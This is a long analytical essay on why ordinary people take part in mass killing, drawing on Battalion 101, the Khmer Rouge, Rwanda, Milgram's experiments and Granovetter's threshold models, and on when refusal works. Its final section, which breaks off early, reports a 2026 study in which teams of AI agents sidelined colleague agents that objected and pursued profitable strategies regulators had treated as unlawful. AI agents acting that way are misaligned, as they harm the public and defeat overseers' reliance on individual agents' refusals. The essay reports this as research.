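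Hinton had the same problem with a former soldier from S-21. Others had told Hinton that the man had killed at least 400 people, and a former prisoner put the figure above 2,000. The man first said that he had only guarded and transported prisoners. When Hinton pressed him, he said that he had killed one or two so that nobody would call him unreliable.

Caspar also studies obedience in the laboratory and reports that people there obey readily, even when ordered to hurt a stranger. Experimenters cannot threaten volunteers with death, so people can obey harmful orders without fearing punishment. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 65 percent of participants continued to what they had been told was a 450-volt shock, though in principle they could leave at any time.

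An order alone does not seem to make people obey. Milgram's experimenter had four scripted prompts for people who hesitated, and only the last was an outright order. According to Williams, it produced the most refusals, and in a later replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, no participant obeyed it. So a former guard who says he killed because of an order has left out why he obeyed it. In Cambodia the reason was often a threat, but it could also have been loyalty to the revolution or the hope of a better post.

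### What the threat of death explains

Coercion explains more in Cambodia than in any of the other cases. It also helps to explain how the killing could go on without the comradeship that Browning found in Battalion 101. The Khmer Rouge usually split up people who had joined together and kept moving them, one at a time, to new units. Members barely talked about anything but work, and they hardly ever told Williams that they had killed out of loyalty to comrades. A policeman at Józefów might worry about leaving the killing to his friends, whereas a man at S-21 had to worry that the person beside him would report him. Ordinary people can evidently be brought to kill even in groups whose members do not trust one another.

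But the purges are weaker evidence of coercion than they first appear, because obedience did not keep people safe. Most of the cadres who died in them were accused of treason, and many had done everything their superiors asked. Sokong said that his colleagues who disappeared had made no mistakes. People still had every reason to think that disobedience would be worse. Sokong also said that nobody at S-21 ever refused an order. If so, he never saw what happened to someone who refused, and his fear of punishment was a guess, though a much better founded one than a German policeman's fear of execution.

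Some people did avoid killing. Chandara, whom Williams also interviewed, had fought for Lon Nol. He joined a Khmer Rouge militia in a commune where nobody knew him, because he thought he would be safer inside it. He said that he arrested people but left the killing to others throughout the regime, and that he still won promotion through hard work. We have only his word that he never killed. But he also said that men who volunteered to kill could expect promotion, and a unit with volunteers had less need to force anybody.

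Other former members described motives that had little to do with fear. Some said people killed to get ahead, and others remembered that killers had better food and lighter work. One killing group did nothing all day but wait for prisoners. Executioners sometimes ate their victims' livers, which was supposed to give them strength but was officially forbidden. Several people also told Williams about private feuds. In one story, a Khmer Rouge soldier came home after the victory, looked for a villager he had quarrelled with before the war, and had him killed on a false charge.

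Williams argues that coercion cannot explain excessive violence, because a person acting under threat has no reason to do more than the minimum. But this assumes that people knew what the minimum was. A Khmer Rouge member who seemed half-hearted could be accused of not having cut himself off from the enemy, so cruelty might look like the safest course. Chandara said that joining the militia was like entering a tiger zone, where he had to become a tiger too. Some of the zeal may therefore have come from fear. Fear does not explain why the soldier went looking for his old neighbour, since no superior would have noticed if he had let the quarrel drop.

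Revenge and the habits of war probably explain more of the early killing than fear of the regime does, though fear probably mattered more later. The Khmer Rouge began executing Lon Nol's officials as soon as they had won, more than a year before Pol Pot announced his hunt for internal enemies. Discipline was already harsh, but the victors of 1975 had less to fear from their own side than the guards of 1977 did, and they had just come out of a war in which about half a million people had died.

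Fear also cannot explain the orders. Him Huy was afraid of Hor, and Hor was afraid of Duch, but someone at the top had to want the prisoners dead before anyone lower down could be threatened for sparing them.

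## Does violence grow by small steps or start at once?

A regime and the people who kill for it can turn to violence at different speeds. The Khmer Rouge began executing Lon Nol's officials as soon as they had won the war, but Sokong, who later beat prisoners to death for them, let an enemy general go at the time. In Germany, the state took eight years to go from boycotting Jewish shops to mass shootings, but most of the policemen in the firing squads at Józefów killed people on the first day they were asked to.

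Escalation can occur in a state's policy, in a local group such as a battalion or a village, or in an individual. We can infer little from a slow change at one of these levels about the other two. Staub's continuum of destruction covers all three, so people who use it may wrongly cite the slow escalation of Nazi policy as proof that individual Germans slowly learned to kill.

Even Nazi extermination policy grew unevenly. The Germans destroyed most of Poland's Jewish communities in the eleven months after March 1942. In his essay on Józefów, Browning calls this assault "not a gradual or incremental program" and compares it to a blitzkrieg. Rwanda also had a slow build-up among its leaders, but many villages then went from peace to extermination within days.

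### How quickly the killing began

Battalion 101 is hard to reconcile with any theory in which each man escalates gradually to murder. Few of its men had probably attacked a Jew before 13 July 1942, yet most of those who began shooting that day continued to the end, and according to Browning they lost count of how many people they had killed.

The men of Second Company first guarded people in the marketplace that day, then loaded them onto lorries, and only then went to the woods to shoot. A defender of Staub could count these as small steps, but if a continuum of destruction can take just a few hours, almost any massacre has one, and the theory no longer explains much. The men of First Company had even less time, going from searching houses to the firing squads after a short lesson from the battalion's doctor.

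In Rwanda, the community that McDoom mapped went from calm to killing the day after the new president's visit. Shaw's *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* describes a "rapid spiral of escalation" as typical of the localities Straus studied, though the pace varied considerably between them. It was the group that escalated in this way, and individual members did not necessarily go through each stage. A farmer who joined on the third day could take part in a manhunt on his first outing, without having done anything milder before.

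This evidence is stronger than most of what perpetrators say about their motives, because it consists largely of dates. It shows that a person can kill without first committing lesser harms. But the policemen had lived through nine years of persecution and the farmers through a civil war, so a person may still need to see others commit such harms before he can kill.

### What became easier afterwards

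A good deal of evidence supports Browning's argument that killing brutalised the policemen. According to his essay, those who shot all day at Józefów found the later operations much easier. After most of them had avoided shooting infants that day, one officer warned his men that they would have to be more energetic in future.

However, by then the division of labour had made the work less horrifying, and the officers had learned whom to leave out. If 100 men shoot and 20 of them cannot bear it, the next firing squad, drawn from the remaining 80, will look hardened even if none of those 80 has changed.

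The drinking suggests that many of the men had not become indifferent. One policeman who did not drink said that most of the others drank so much only because of the many shootings, since such a life was intolerable sober.

The best evidence of change in individuals comes from the men who were horrified in the woods at Józefów and later volunteered for firing squads and for searches that often ended with a policeman shooting somebody at close range. Selection cannot explain this change, because these are the same men. A Rwandan killer, Jean-Baptiste Murangira, described a similar change in himself: "At first killing was obligatory; afterwards, we got used to it" (quoted in Jarrett, 2012, *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*). He added that in the end the men needed no orders. Someone trying to excuse himself would be unlikely to say that, though Murangira does present his cruelty as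 something that had happened to him.

Men do not seem to have needed to shoot in a first massacre before taking part in later ones. The Luxembourgers in Battalion 101 probably did not shoot at Józefów, but one witness remembered them being at every later action of their company.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Writers who believe that harm grows by steps often cite Milgram's obedience experiments. An experimenter told a volunteer, called the teacher, to give a learner an electric shock after each wrong answer and to make each shock one step stronger than the last. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. The machine had thirty switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of only 15, so a person who had just given 300 volts had no obvious reason to refuse to give 315.

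The number of people who went to the end depended heavily on the set-up. Most of the figures below come from Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*, and the last comes from Browning.

| Version of the experiment | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, out of hearing (pilot study) | 100% |
| Teacher did not have to give the shocks himself | 92.5% |
| Learner in another room, banging on the wall at 300 volts | 65% |
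| Learner in another room, protesting aloud | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a plate | 30% |

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum shock. (This is Nick Haslam, not the Haslam who studied mock prisons with Reicher.) Of the features the researchers examined, the most powerful was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to give constantly rising shocks (*Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*, The Conversation). When teachers could choose the level themselves, very few reached the top.

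This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of small steps, because it changes two things at once. Teachers who chose their own shock level had no rising scale to follow and nobody telling them to hurt the learner more. To measure the effect of the steps alone, an experimenter would have to order some people to climb gradually to 450 volts and others to start there.

Browning describes another version of Milgram's experiment in which the pressure to escalate came from a group. Three people each proposed a shock level, and the experimenter told them to use the lowest one proposed. Two of the three were actors, who always spoke first and proposed one step more each time. The real participant could keep the shocks at the minimum by proposing it. When participants chose alone, they almost always chose the minimum. With the actors, they ended up on average about halfway between no increase and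 the actors' steady climb, though individuals varied widely. So colleagues who escalate can lead a person to escalate too, even when he has a veto.

Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, compared eight versions of the experiment and found that in every one, participants were most likely to refuse to continue at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. His cries became much worse after that, but refusals did not increase with them. Packer suggests that those who refused thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

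In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) ran 70 adults through one version of Milgram's experiment only as far as the learner's protest at 150 volts, to spare them the rest, and found obedience only slightly below Milgram's. He could guess what would have followed because 79 percent of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts in that version had continued to the end. Since 65 percent of all participants went to the end, about 82 percent must have passed 150 volts. This means about 18 percent stopped in the first ten steps and about 17 percent in the remaining twenty, when the learner was screaming and then fell silent.

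We would expect this pattern if each shock committed people more deeply to the next, but also if the people most inclined to stop did so at the first good opportunity and left the more compliant ones behind. The same problem arises with the firing squads, where a group that has hardened is difficult to distinguish from one that has lost its more reluctant members. Packer's result does count against one simple version of the theory, in which people go on because they never notice a difference between one step and the next. Many noticed one at 150 volts, when the learner's request to be released gave them something to decide.

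Reicher and Haslam interpret Milgram's results much as they interpreted the Stanford experiment. They argue that the volunteers did harm because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific cause, a view they call "engaged followership". PsyPost's *Social identification not obedience might motivate unspeakable acts* describes a study in which social psychologists and students rated how far each version of Milgram's experiment would make a participant identify with the experimenter or with the learner. The ratings predicted the results well. More people went to the end in versions that encouraged them to identify with the experimenter rather than the learner.

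The raters were judging descriptions, though, and nobody had asked Milgram's participants whom they identified with. The psychologists among the raters may also have known the experiments' results. If the interpretation is right, the slow rise from 15 volts matters less than it seems, because someone who believed in the experiment might have accepted a steep rise too.

The shootings at Józefów suggest that violence does not have to grow by small steps. The policemen started with killing, and they stood right next to their victims, yet Browning estimates that 80 to 90 percent went through with it. In Milgram's version with physical contact, the teachers started with a trivial shock, and only 30 percent went to the end. Comparing these percentages can't show how much small steps matter, because the policemen were also influenced by their comrades, the war and years of antisemitic propaganda.

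### Experiments with woodlice

Nobody can test in a laboratory whether killing one person makes it easier to kill another, so the psychologist Andy Martens and his colleagues used woodlice. Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens' Extermination Machine* (2012) quotes their description of the "extermination machine" they built from a coffee grinder with a tube on top. A hidden stopper in the tube kept the woodlice away from the blades, so none died. Torn paper inside the grinder imitated the sound of crushed bodies, and the participants believed they were killing the animals.

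*Killing Begets Killing* (2007) was the first paper in a line of research in which the experimenter told some people to kill more animals than others at the start, then let everyone continue at their own pace. A 2010 follow-up, whose abstract Lewis (2010) reprinted in *Crossing the Line*, had people kill either one animal or five in the first stage. According to Jarrett, people who had killed more on instruction also tended to kill more by choice, but only if they thought the killing was real.

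A weakness of this design is that an experimenter who asks for five deaths instead of one may seem to approve of killing, and the participant may simply be trying to please him. Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, therefore gave everybody the same instructions and compared each person's first round with their second. Fifty participants each had 12 seconds to put as many of 21 woodlice as they liked into the machine, and then another 12 seconds to do it again. The experimenters had warmed the woodlice with a hair dryer so that they would move and nobody could think they were already dead. Half the participants knew that the machine was blocked.

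| What participants believed | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| The machine was killing the woodlice | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| The killing was only simulated | about 5.5 | about 5.5 |

The people who thought they were killing woodlice put in 0.8 more on average the second time. Practice cannot explain the increase, because those who knew it was a simulation had just as much practice and did not speed up.

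In Martens and Kosloff's figures, people who believed they were killing started below the others and only caught up in the second round. Martens and Kosloff conclude that killing escalates, but the figures better fit a more modest conclusion. These people seem to have hesitated at first and then stopped hesitating, which is different from acquiring an appetite for killing. Browning describes roughly the same change in the policemen who found later operations easier.

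The effect is small and was found in about 25 people, and all three papers come from Martens and his collaborators. The participants were alone, had no reason to hate woodlice and faced no consequences. The experiments make it more plausible that a first killing lowers resistance to a second. They don't show how strong the effect would be in a man who had shot a child. He might equally be too shaken to go on.

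### How a crowd can escalate though nobody changes

In all these accounts, a group becomes more violent because its members change, but the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a group can become more violent even if they don't. He assumed that each person has a fixed threshold, the number or share of others who must act before he joins in. A person with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, and a person with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others are rioting.

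His best-known example is a square with 100 people in it, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One rioter is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and two are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters drops from 100 to one. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

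The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r, because then everybody who would join at the current level has already done so.

Granovetter got a similar result when the thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above 12.2, nearly all 100 do, even though the average threshold is still 25. The wider spread gives the group just enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

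Chance has a similar effect. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half will produce at most one rioter, because they contain either no instigator or nobody to follow him. So two Rwandan villages could have held the same mixture of opinions about Tutsis, and one could have turned violent while the other stayed peaceful. In that case, the villagers' attitudes would not explain the difference.

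The model is more realistic if people give more weight to what their friends do. A man who joins once half the crowd is rioting would stay out if 48 of 100 people were rioting and he weighed them all equally. But if he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of them are rioting, and each friend counts double, he reacts as though 63 out of 120 were rioting. That is 52.5 percent, so he joins. Influence of this kind would produce the pattern McDoom found in Rwanda, where people were more likely to take part if their neighbours and relatives did, though his map cannot show that this was the reason.

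A person can have a low threshold without approving of what he does. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither thought stealing cars was right nor particularly wanted to do it. None could admit this without losing status, so each joined in once the others had. The policeman who stayed in the ranks at Józefów for fear of looking like a coward was in a very similar position. The boys' behavior also suggests why Goldhagen was too quick to infer from the number of killers that they approved of the killing.

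The model has limits as an account of mass killing. In the model, people choose freely and one after another, whereas the policemen had orders and fired together on a sergeant's command. It can include threats, which make holding back riskier, but it does not explain where people's thresholds come from. Granovetter accepts that it is of little use if nearly all the thresholds are 0 or 100 percent, because then people are not reacting to one another. In the model's terms, Goldhagen's view is that most of the killers had thresholds close to 0 once the state had given its permission.

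A real riot may also depend less on the exact mixture of people than the one in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour reduces this dependence. Someone who normally waits for two others will occasionally join just one, which can keep a riot growing when no one would normally join next.

### When an intervention would work

These mechanisms imply different times to intervene. If killing changes the killer, the best time is before the first killing, and each further killing makes intervention harder. Staub therefore hopes that early public reactions can counteract the changes in perpetrators. A killer stopped late would still be ready to kill again somewhere else.

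If thresholds drive the violence, a small intervention can be enough, provided it targets the right person. In Granovetter's square, removing the instigator at the start prevents the riot, and removing the first person to follow him leaves a single rioter. Removing the person with a threshold of 80 still leaves 80 people rioting. Once all 100 have joined, the effect of arresting the instigator depends on whether people stop as readily as they start. If they do, the person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others rioting and goes home. That leaves too few for the person with threshold 98, and so on until everyone has left. If people who have joined never leave, as in Granovetter's simplest version, the other 99 keep rioting. Killing probably makes leaving harder, and Staub's mechanism could then work together with Granovetter's. Thresholds would explain how the violence spread, and the changes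 in the killers would explain why it lasted.

Milgram's results suggest that outsiders trying to stop violence could look for moments when perpetrators must decide whether to continue. More participants stopped when the learner asked to be let go than when his screams grew louder, so an outsider might achieve more by making a direct demand than by pointing out that the violence was getting worse. On the engaged-followership reading, discrediting the leader or his cause matters more than timing. If a government intended to kill from the beginning and went only as fast as it safely could, early protests might delay it without changing its aim.

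Straus's study of Rwanda included the only commune under government control where genocide did not take place. The *Review of Straus* reports that escalation there stalled because the RPF arrived in a neighbouring commune, and that Straus took this as a sign that a very rapid international response could have made a difference. The case shows that escalation can be stopped after it has begun, but not why it stopped. An approaching army makes joining riskier for everybody and also arrives before most men have killed, and either could explain the result.

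Researchers would need to follow the same people from one occasion to the next to tell the mechanisms apart. Józefów allows a crude comparison, because Trapp assigned tasks by company. Much of Third Company guarded the village while First and Second Companies supplied the firing squads. If shooting changes people, men in those two companies should have been more willing to shoot in the following weeks than the men who had stood guard. But the companies had different officers, so the comparison would be convincing only if it held across many battalions.

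Researchers can estimate thresholds from the order in which people join. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 of the villages to work out which kinds of women adopted family planning early or late, then predicted the outcome in the other five. The predictions were often very accurate when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in their thresholds, and worse than those of ordinary methods when they explained less. The test may overstate the model's accuracy, because some of those characteristics may have resulted from adopting family planning rather than caused it.

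Rwandan court records with reliable dates might allow something similar for killing. The order in which men stopped would be even more useful, but not enough by itself, because under both accounts the first to join should be the last to stop, either because they had the lowest thresholds or because they had killed for longest. Researchers could better distinguish the accounts by comparing when men who joined on the same day stopped, if some had killed and others had only stood at a roadblock.

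## What refusers and bystanders changed

Some of the policemen at Józefów refused to shoot or could not continue, but by nightfall the battalion had killed about 1,500 people. In his essay on the massacre, Browning concludes that Trapp's offer to excuse the men "did not matter", because the battalion killed the Jews it had been told to kill, like any other unit. Elsewhere, opposition sometimes saved lives, though less often and less completely than people tend to remember.

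### How many refused

Browning's estimate that 10 to 20 percent did not shoot is less precise than it sounds, because he applies it to two different groups. In *Ordinary Men* he first applies it to the men assigned to the firing squads at Józefów. In the last chapter he applies it to the whole battalion, putting the minority who did not become killers at perhaps 10 percent and certainly no more than 20. The essay gives no percentage, only a "fairly significant number" who never shot or could not go on. A man who stood guard around the village all day had not refused to shoot anybody, and he may well have shot people that autumn.

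No roster of the firing squads survives, so Browning had to rely on statements from 210 former members, fewer than half the battalion. Many of them described particular men asking for other duties, slipping away or deliberately missing their targets. His estimate of how many men avoided shooting could be too high, because those who had shot had good reason to deny it, or too low, because a man who had quietly kept busy around the lorries might have escaped notice.

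Goldhagen objected in a note to his book that Browning's estimate of how many men refused in Battalion 101 has no basis in evidence. In the debate with Goldhagen and colleagues, Browning said he had "hazarded" the estimate and defended it with comparisons, such as the three refusers among thirteen policemen at Mir. These comparisons make the figure plausible but don't establish it, so Goldhagen is right that it is uncertain. It is much more certain that a minority refused, because several witnesses described individual cases.

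Browning also argued that a small minority of refusers implies a larger group who disliked the killing but went along with it. This seems likely if reluctance varied in degree, since some men must have come close to stopping without doing so. But if the refusers approved of the killing and stopped only because they could not stand the blood, as Goldhagen suspects, the men who came close to stopping may have approved of it too.

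### Why the killing went on

The men could still choose not to shoot after the first day, as Browning told the Psychiatry Podcast. Some kept refusing, and the officers arranged the work around them.

Officers could easily replace a man who dropped out. If seven men drop out of a squad of 35, the other 28 each have to shoot a quarter more people, or an officer has to find seven substitutes. At Józefów the officers had far more men than that to draw on. When the shooting went too slowly, they sent Second Company into the woods and brought Third Company in to guard the marketplace. Some of the men whom First Sergeant Kammer had excused from shooting still helped by standing guard along the road to the forest.

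Lieutenant Buchmann's case shows how little even an officer's refusal could change. After Józefów he told Trapp that he would take no further part in actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to. Battalion headquarters then sent orders for these actions to his deputy, and his platoon, including the Luxembourgers, went without him.

The officers also learned which men to leave out of the killings. They sent the first man who had stepped forward at Józefów on almost every operation against partisans but not on the hunts for Jews. They likewise kept the craftsman who had refused off the firing squads, because they wanted only "men" with them and considered him "no man". Excusing such people may even have sped up the killing, since a policeman who vomited, shot wide or ran into the trees would slow everyone down, and the officers could avoid this by giving him guard duty.

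### Why persuasion was more dangerous

Policemen who asked only to be excused themselves, for example by saying they were too weak to shoot, usually got off lightly. Those who urged others not to shoot faced courts martial, and telling comrades that the shooting was murder would have amounted to asking them to stop. Browning cites only one testimony about these courts martial, so we do not know how often they happened, but they fit the regime's conduct elsewhere. The authorities beheaded students of the White Rose, a resistance group in Munich, for handing out leaflets that condemned the mass murders.

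Milgram's experiments suggest why a regime might fear open refusal more than quiet withdrawal. In one version, actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to continue, and ninety percent of the participants then stopped too, compared with about a third in the standard versions. The participants risked nothing by stopping, so the effect would probably be weaker in a police battalion.

Something similar happened on a small scale at Józefów, where the others stepped out only after Trapp had protected the first man to do so. Nobody in Second Company accepted the offer to step out. Most of those who withdrew later did so one at a time in the forest, where few of the others could see them, and pleaded weakness. A man with doubts therefore had little reason to think that others shared them.

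### People who both killed and rescued

The same person could kill some people and protect others, which a count of refusers can obscure. During the Rwandan genocide, a soldier decided to kill a Tutsi girl named Marthe, who was cowering in a pit, because she had not returned his greeting. A militiaman who knew her told the soldier there was no point, pushed him away and paid him about 25 dollars to leave. The militiaman had killed other Tutsis earlier that day. The sociologist Aliza Luft (2014) recounts the story, which she takes from Alison Des Forges's investigation for Human Rights Watch.

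*Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide* (Luft, 2015) examines when the same people killed, stopped killing or saved somebody. It compares 31 interviews with Hutu perpetrators, published by other researchers, with human rights reports and trial records.

Men with money could sometimes pay to avoid taking part, but poor farmers often could not. A wealthy man named Fréderic paid a local organiser 7,000 francs to leave him alone, and others described fines of about 2,000 francs for men who shirked. The presence of other people also mattered. Olivier, a militiaman whom Fujii interviewed, showed a neighbour's boy a safe path out because he had met him alone. He said it was hard to save anyone in a big group, since the others would tell you to do the killing yourself.

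Some people killed to save others. One man asked a local official to spare his Tutsi parents-in-law, and the official put him at the front of the attack on other Tutsis. Another said that the authorities had agreed to leave his friends alone if they killed the rest of the people on a list. Both men are hard to classify as only killers or only rescuers, because the rescue and the murders were part of the same bargain.

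Campbell (2010) argues that such cases defeat any theory that explains killing and rescuing by the traits of persons or groups, since the same person did both. That goes a little too far, because traits could still influence how much pressure a person needs before he kills, and some people may refuse under almost any pressure. But a label such as "perpetrator" or "rescuer" describes what someone has done and poorly predicts what he will do the next day among different people. Among the German policemen, too, the man who shot three people at Józefów and deliberately missed the fourth was both a perpetrator and a refuser in the same morning, and Buchmann, the battalion's most open critic, once led his men to a killing site.

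Luft's evidence cannot show how common such changes were. She was looking for them, 31 interviews is a small sample, and killers like to remember saving someone. Olivier seems to be the only source for his story. Luft also found that people became less likely to change sides as the genocide went on. Many described their first killings as horrifying and later ones as routine, and Luft concludes that seeing the victims as less than human was often a result of killing rather than its cause.

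### Local leaders in Rwanda

Butare, in southern Rwanda, stayed largely peaceful for two weeks after the president's death. About a quarter of its people were Tutsis, and its prefect told his subordinates to prevent violence. Extremists then removed and killed him. The interim president came and told residents to "get out of the way and let us work", and outsiders arrived to start the massacres. They attacked Tutsis and also Hutus who resisted. After seeing what happened to people who did not take part, many who had refused until then joined in.

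In the commune of Giti, the burgomaster (mayor) travelled around to discourage attacks and kept his post, and most Tutsis survived. But the rebel army arrived quickly, and the burgomaster said that violence could have broken out if attackers had come in from neighbouring areas. His efforts may have been enough only because he did not have to keep them up for long.

Luft thinks outsiders could use such differences. In an article for Good Authority, Luft suggests giving money or military support to moderate strongholds such as Butare early, before people get used to killing. In a later essay, *Genocide*, Luft also proposes strengthening moderate local authorities. Money might have helped some people in Butare buy their way out, but it would hardly have saved the prefecture. Local leaders there needed armed protection because the government could replace a prefect and send in soldiers.

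### Bulgaria in 1943

Bulgaria joined the war on Germany's side in 1941 and occupied parts of Greece and Yugoslavia. In February 1943 its commissioner for Jewish affairs agreed with a German envoy to deport 20,000 Jews. The occupied territories did not have that many, so several thousand would have to come from Bulgaria itself.

The plan leaked, and in early March a delegation from the town of Kyustendil went to Sofia to see Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament. Peshev and several other deputies confronted the interior minister, who suspended the deportations from Bulgaria's pre-war territory. Peshev then organised a letter of protest, which 42 other members of parliament signed, mostly from the government's side. Leaders of the Orthodox Church protested too, and the deportations from pre-war Bulgaria never took place. Nearly 50,000 Jews there survived the war.

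But that same month Bulgarian forces rounded up more than 11,000 Jews in the occupied territories and handed them over to the Germans, who murdered almost all of them at Treblinka. Bulgaria had denied these Jews citizenship, and they had far fewer influential people in Sofia to speak for them. The government also persecuted the Jews it did not deport, expelling most of Sofia's Jews to the provinces that spring, confiscating property and keeping Jewish men at forced labour. Peshev lost his post as deputy speaker.

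The protests may not fully explain the suspension. Germany had just lost the battle of Stalingrad, which gave King Boris III a reason to be careful about crimes the victors might hold him responsible for. Still, the suspension came right after the deputies' visit, which suggests that the protests had at least some influence. The protesters were also unusually hard to ignore or replace, because the government depended on its own majority in parliament and the Germans depended on Bulgarian police to make the arrests.

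### The killing of disabled Germans

In a sermon in August 1941, Clemens von Galen, the bishop of Münster, condemned the murder of disabled Germans and warned that the same reasoning could be used to justify killing invalids and badly wounded soldiers. Copies of the sermon spread widely. Three weeks after he gave it, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings in the killing programme.

Bishop Galen was too prominent to arrest easily during the war, though Browning thinks his visibility and status barely saved him. Less prominent people lacked that protection. In 1943 the regime executed three priests from Lübeck who had helped circulate Galen's sermons.

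Historians disagree about how much the protests achieved. The programme had gassed about 70,000 people by its own count, roughly its planners' target, so they may have been ready to stop anyway. Doctors and nurses went on murdering patients with drugs and starvation in many separate institutions, where the deaths were harder to recognise as a programme, and they probably killed more people after the halt than before it. The protests may well have forced the regime to hide the killing better. Galen made no comparable public protest on behalf of the Jews.

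### A radio drama about dissent

The historical cases leave it unclear whether anyone can deliberately make people more willing to speak up. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested this in Rwanda ten years after the genocide. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009) reports her study of *Musekeweya*, or "New Dawn", a radio soap opera whose messages drew on Staub's ideas. The show follows two fictional villages that slide into violence. A young couple, one from each village, start a youth movement for peace and defy the leaders who want war. Other characters explain that violence builds gradually and that passive bystanders contribute to it.

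Paluck chose twelve communities, matched them in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya* and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Each community had 40 participants, for a total of 480. Rwandan assistants visited every month for a year with four episodes on a portable stereo, and people listened in groups, as they usually did. At the end, the researchers interviewed everyone, held group discussions and gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes. They then noted how people talked about sharing them.

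The programme did not change personal beliefs in the ways its makers had hoped. Both sets of listeners were equally likely to agree that mass violence grows out of small acts. Nearly a quarter of all participants did not think that passive bystanders were partly responsible, and many of these remembered being unarmed and helpless in 1994. One participant said the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain". Two beliefs shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended. People who had heard *Musekeweya* were less likely to think that traumatised people could recover. In group discussions they also named "evil people" as a cause of violence more often (17.4 percent compared with 4.9 percent), although the programme taught that average people can become violent.

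Listeners did change their view of how people in their community behaved or ought to behave. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. They also behaved differently in front of their neighbours.

| Measure | *Musekeweya* | Health drama |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that bystanders share responsibility (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.11 | 3.21 |
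| Agreement that it is naive to trust people (scale of 1 to 4) | 1.81 | 2.01 |
| Comments in group discussions flatly denying local mistrust | 7% | 39% |
| Dissenting opinions about sharing the stereo, six communities | 7 | 1 |

In private interviews, both sets of listeners had reported about the same amount of mistrust, so the denials in the health groups probably reflect what people were willing to say in front of the group. Somebody usually proposed giving the stereo to the local authority. The health groups mostly agreed at once, while the *Musekeweya* groups more often argued about it.

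Paluck concludes that changing perceived norms may do more to change behaviour than changing beliefs does. That would help explain how a group can begin to dissent while its members' beliefs stay much the same. But the evidence about behaviour is weak. The *Musekeweya* community raised more dissenting opinions in four of the six pairs, and the other two pairs were tied. Even if the drama had no effect, all four untied pairs would differ in the same direction one time in eight. Norms and beliefs are also hard to separate, since "it is naive to trust" could count as either.

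Arguing about a stereo is much safer than defying a militia, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But the subject is relevant to mass violence because, as Paluck and Green point out in a companion paper, *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, too much deference to authority may allow leaders to orchestrate killing.

### When refusal has an effect

Refusal seems to work best when it is early, visible and collective, and when those in charge cannot easily replace the people who refuse. Some of these conditions matter more than others, and they matter for different reasons.

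Refusing early matters most for the people who would otherwise kill, because killing seems to become easier with practice. Governments can sometimes change course much later. Bulgaria had been persecuting its Jews for two years before the deputies intervened, and the German programme had already killed tens of thousands of disabled people when Galen spoke out. In both cases, the opponents' standing partly made up for the delay.

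Open refusal makes it easier for others to join, but it also lets the authorities see whom to punish. Open refusers therefore need either protection, such as Trapp gave his men and Galen had through his position, or enough others refusing with them to deter punishment. Butare's prefect refused openly and early, but he had neither an army nor a government behind him.

How hard people are to replace probably matters most, and the refusers of Battalion 101 were easy to replace. An individual who declines a task that somebody else will do, whether a policeman or an AI agent in a team, avoids taking part in the harm but doesn't prevent it. Globocnik had about 1,500 Order Police for the whole Lublin district. If a fifth of Battalion 101 refused to shoot, he lost roughly 100 men from the firing squads but could still put most of them on guard. If the whole battalion had refused to shoot, guard people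 or load the trains, he would have lost a third of his policemen in the summer when he needed them most.

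## Experiments on groups of AI agents

At Józefów, the officers excused men who would not shoot and carried on with the others. In 2026, researchers saw something similar, with far less at stake, in simulated consulting firms staffed entirely by AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as files, code and messages. When some agents objected to what a client wanted, their colleagues stopped writing to them and finished the proposal without them.

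Developers mostly train and test language models one at a time. A model is aligned if it follows its developer's stated standards of conduct, for example by refusing to help with a fraud. The researchers set up the consulting firms to test whether agents that are aligned individually are still aligned as a group.

### Teams against single agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model across 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote a business proposal. Each of these was based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company, so the agents could choose a profitable strategy that a regulator had already treated as unlawful. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software, in one case to recommend news articles and in the other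 to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

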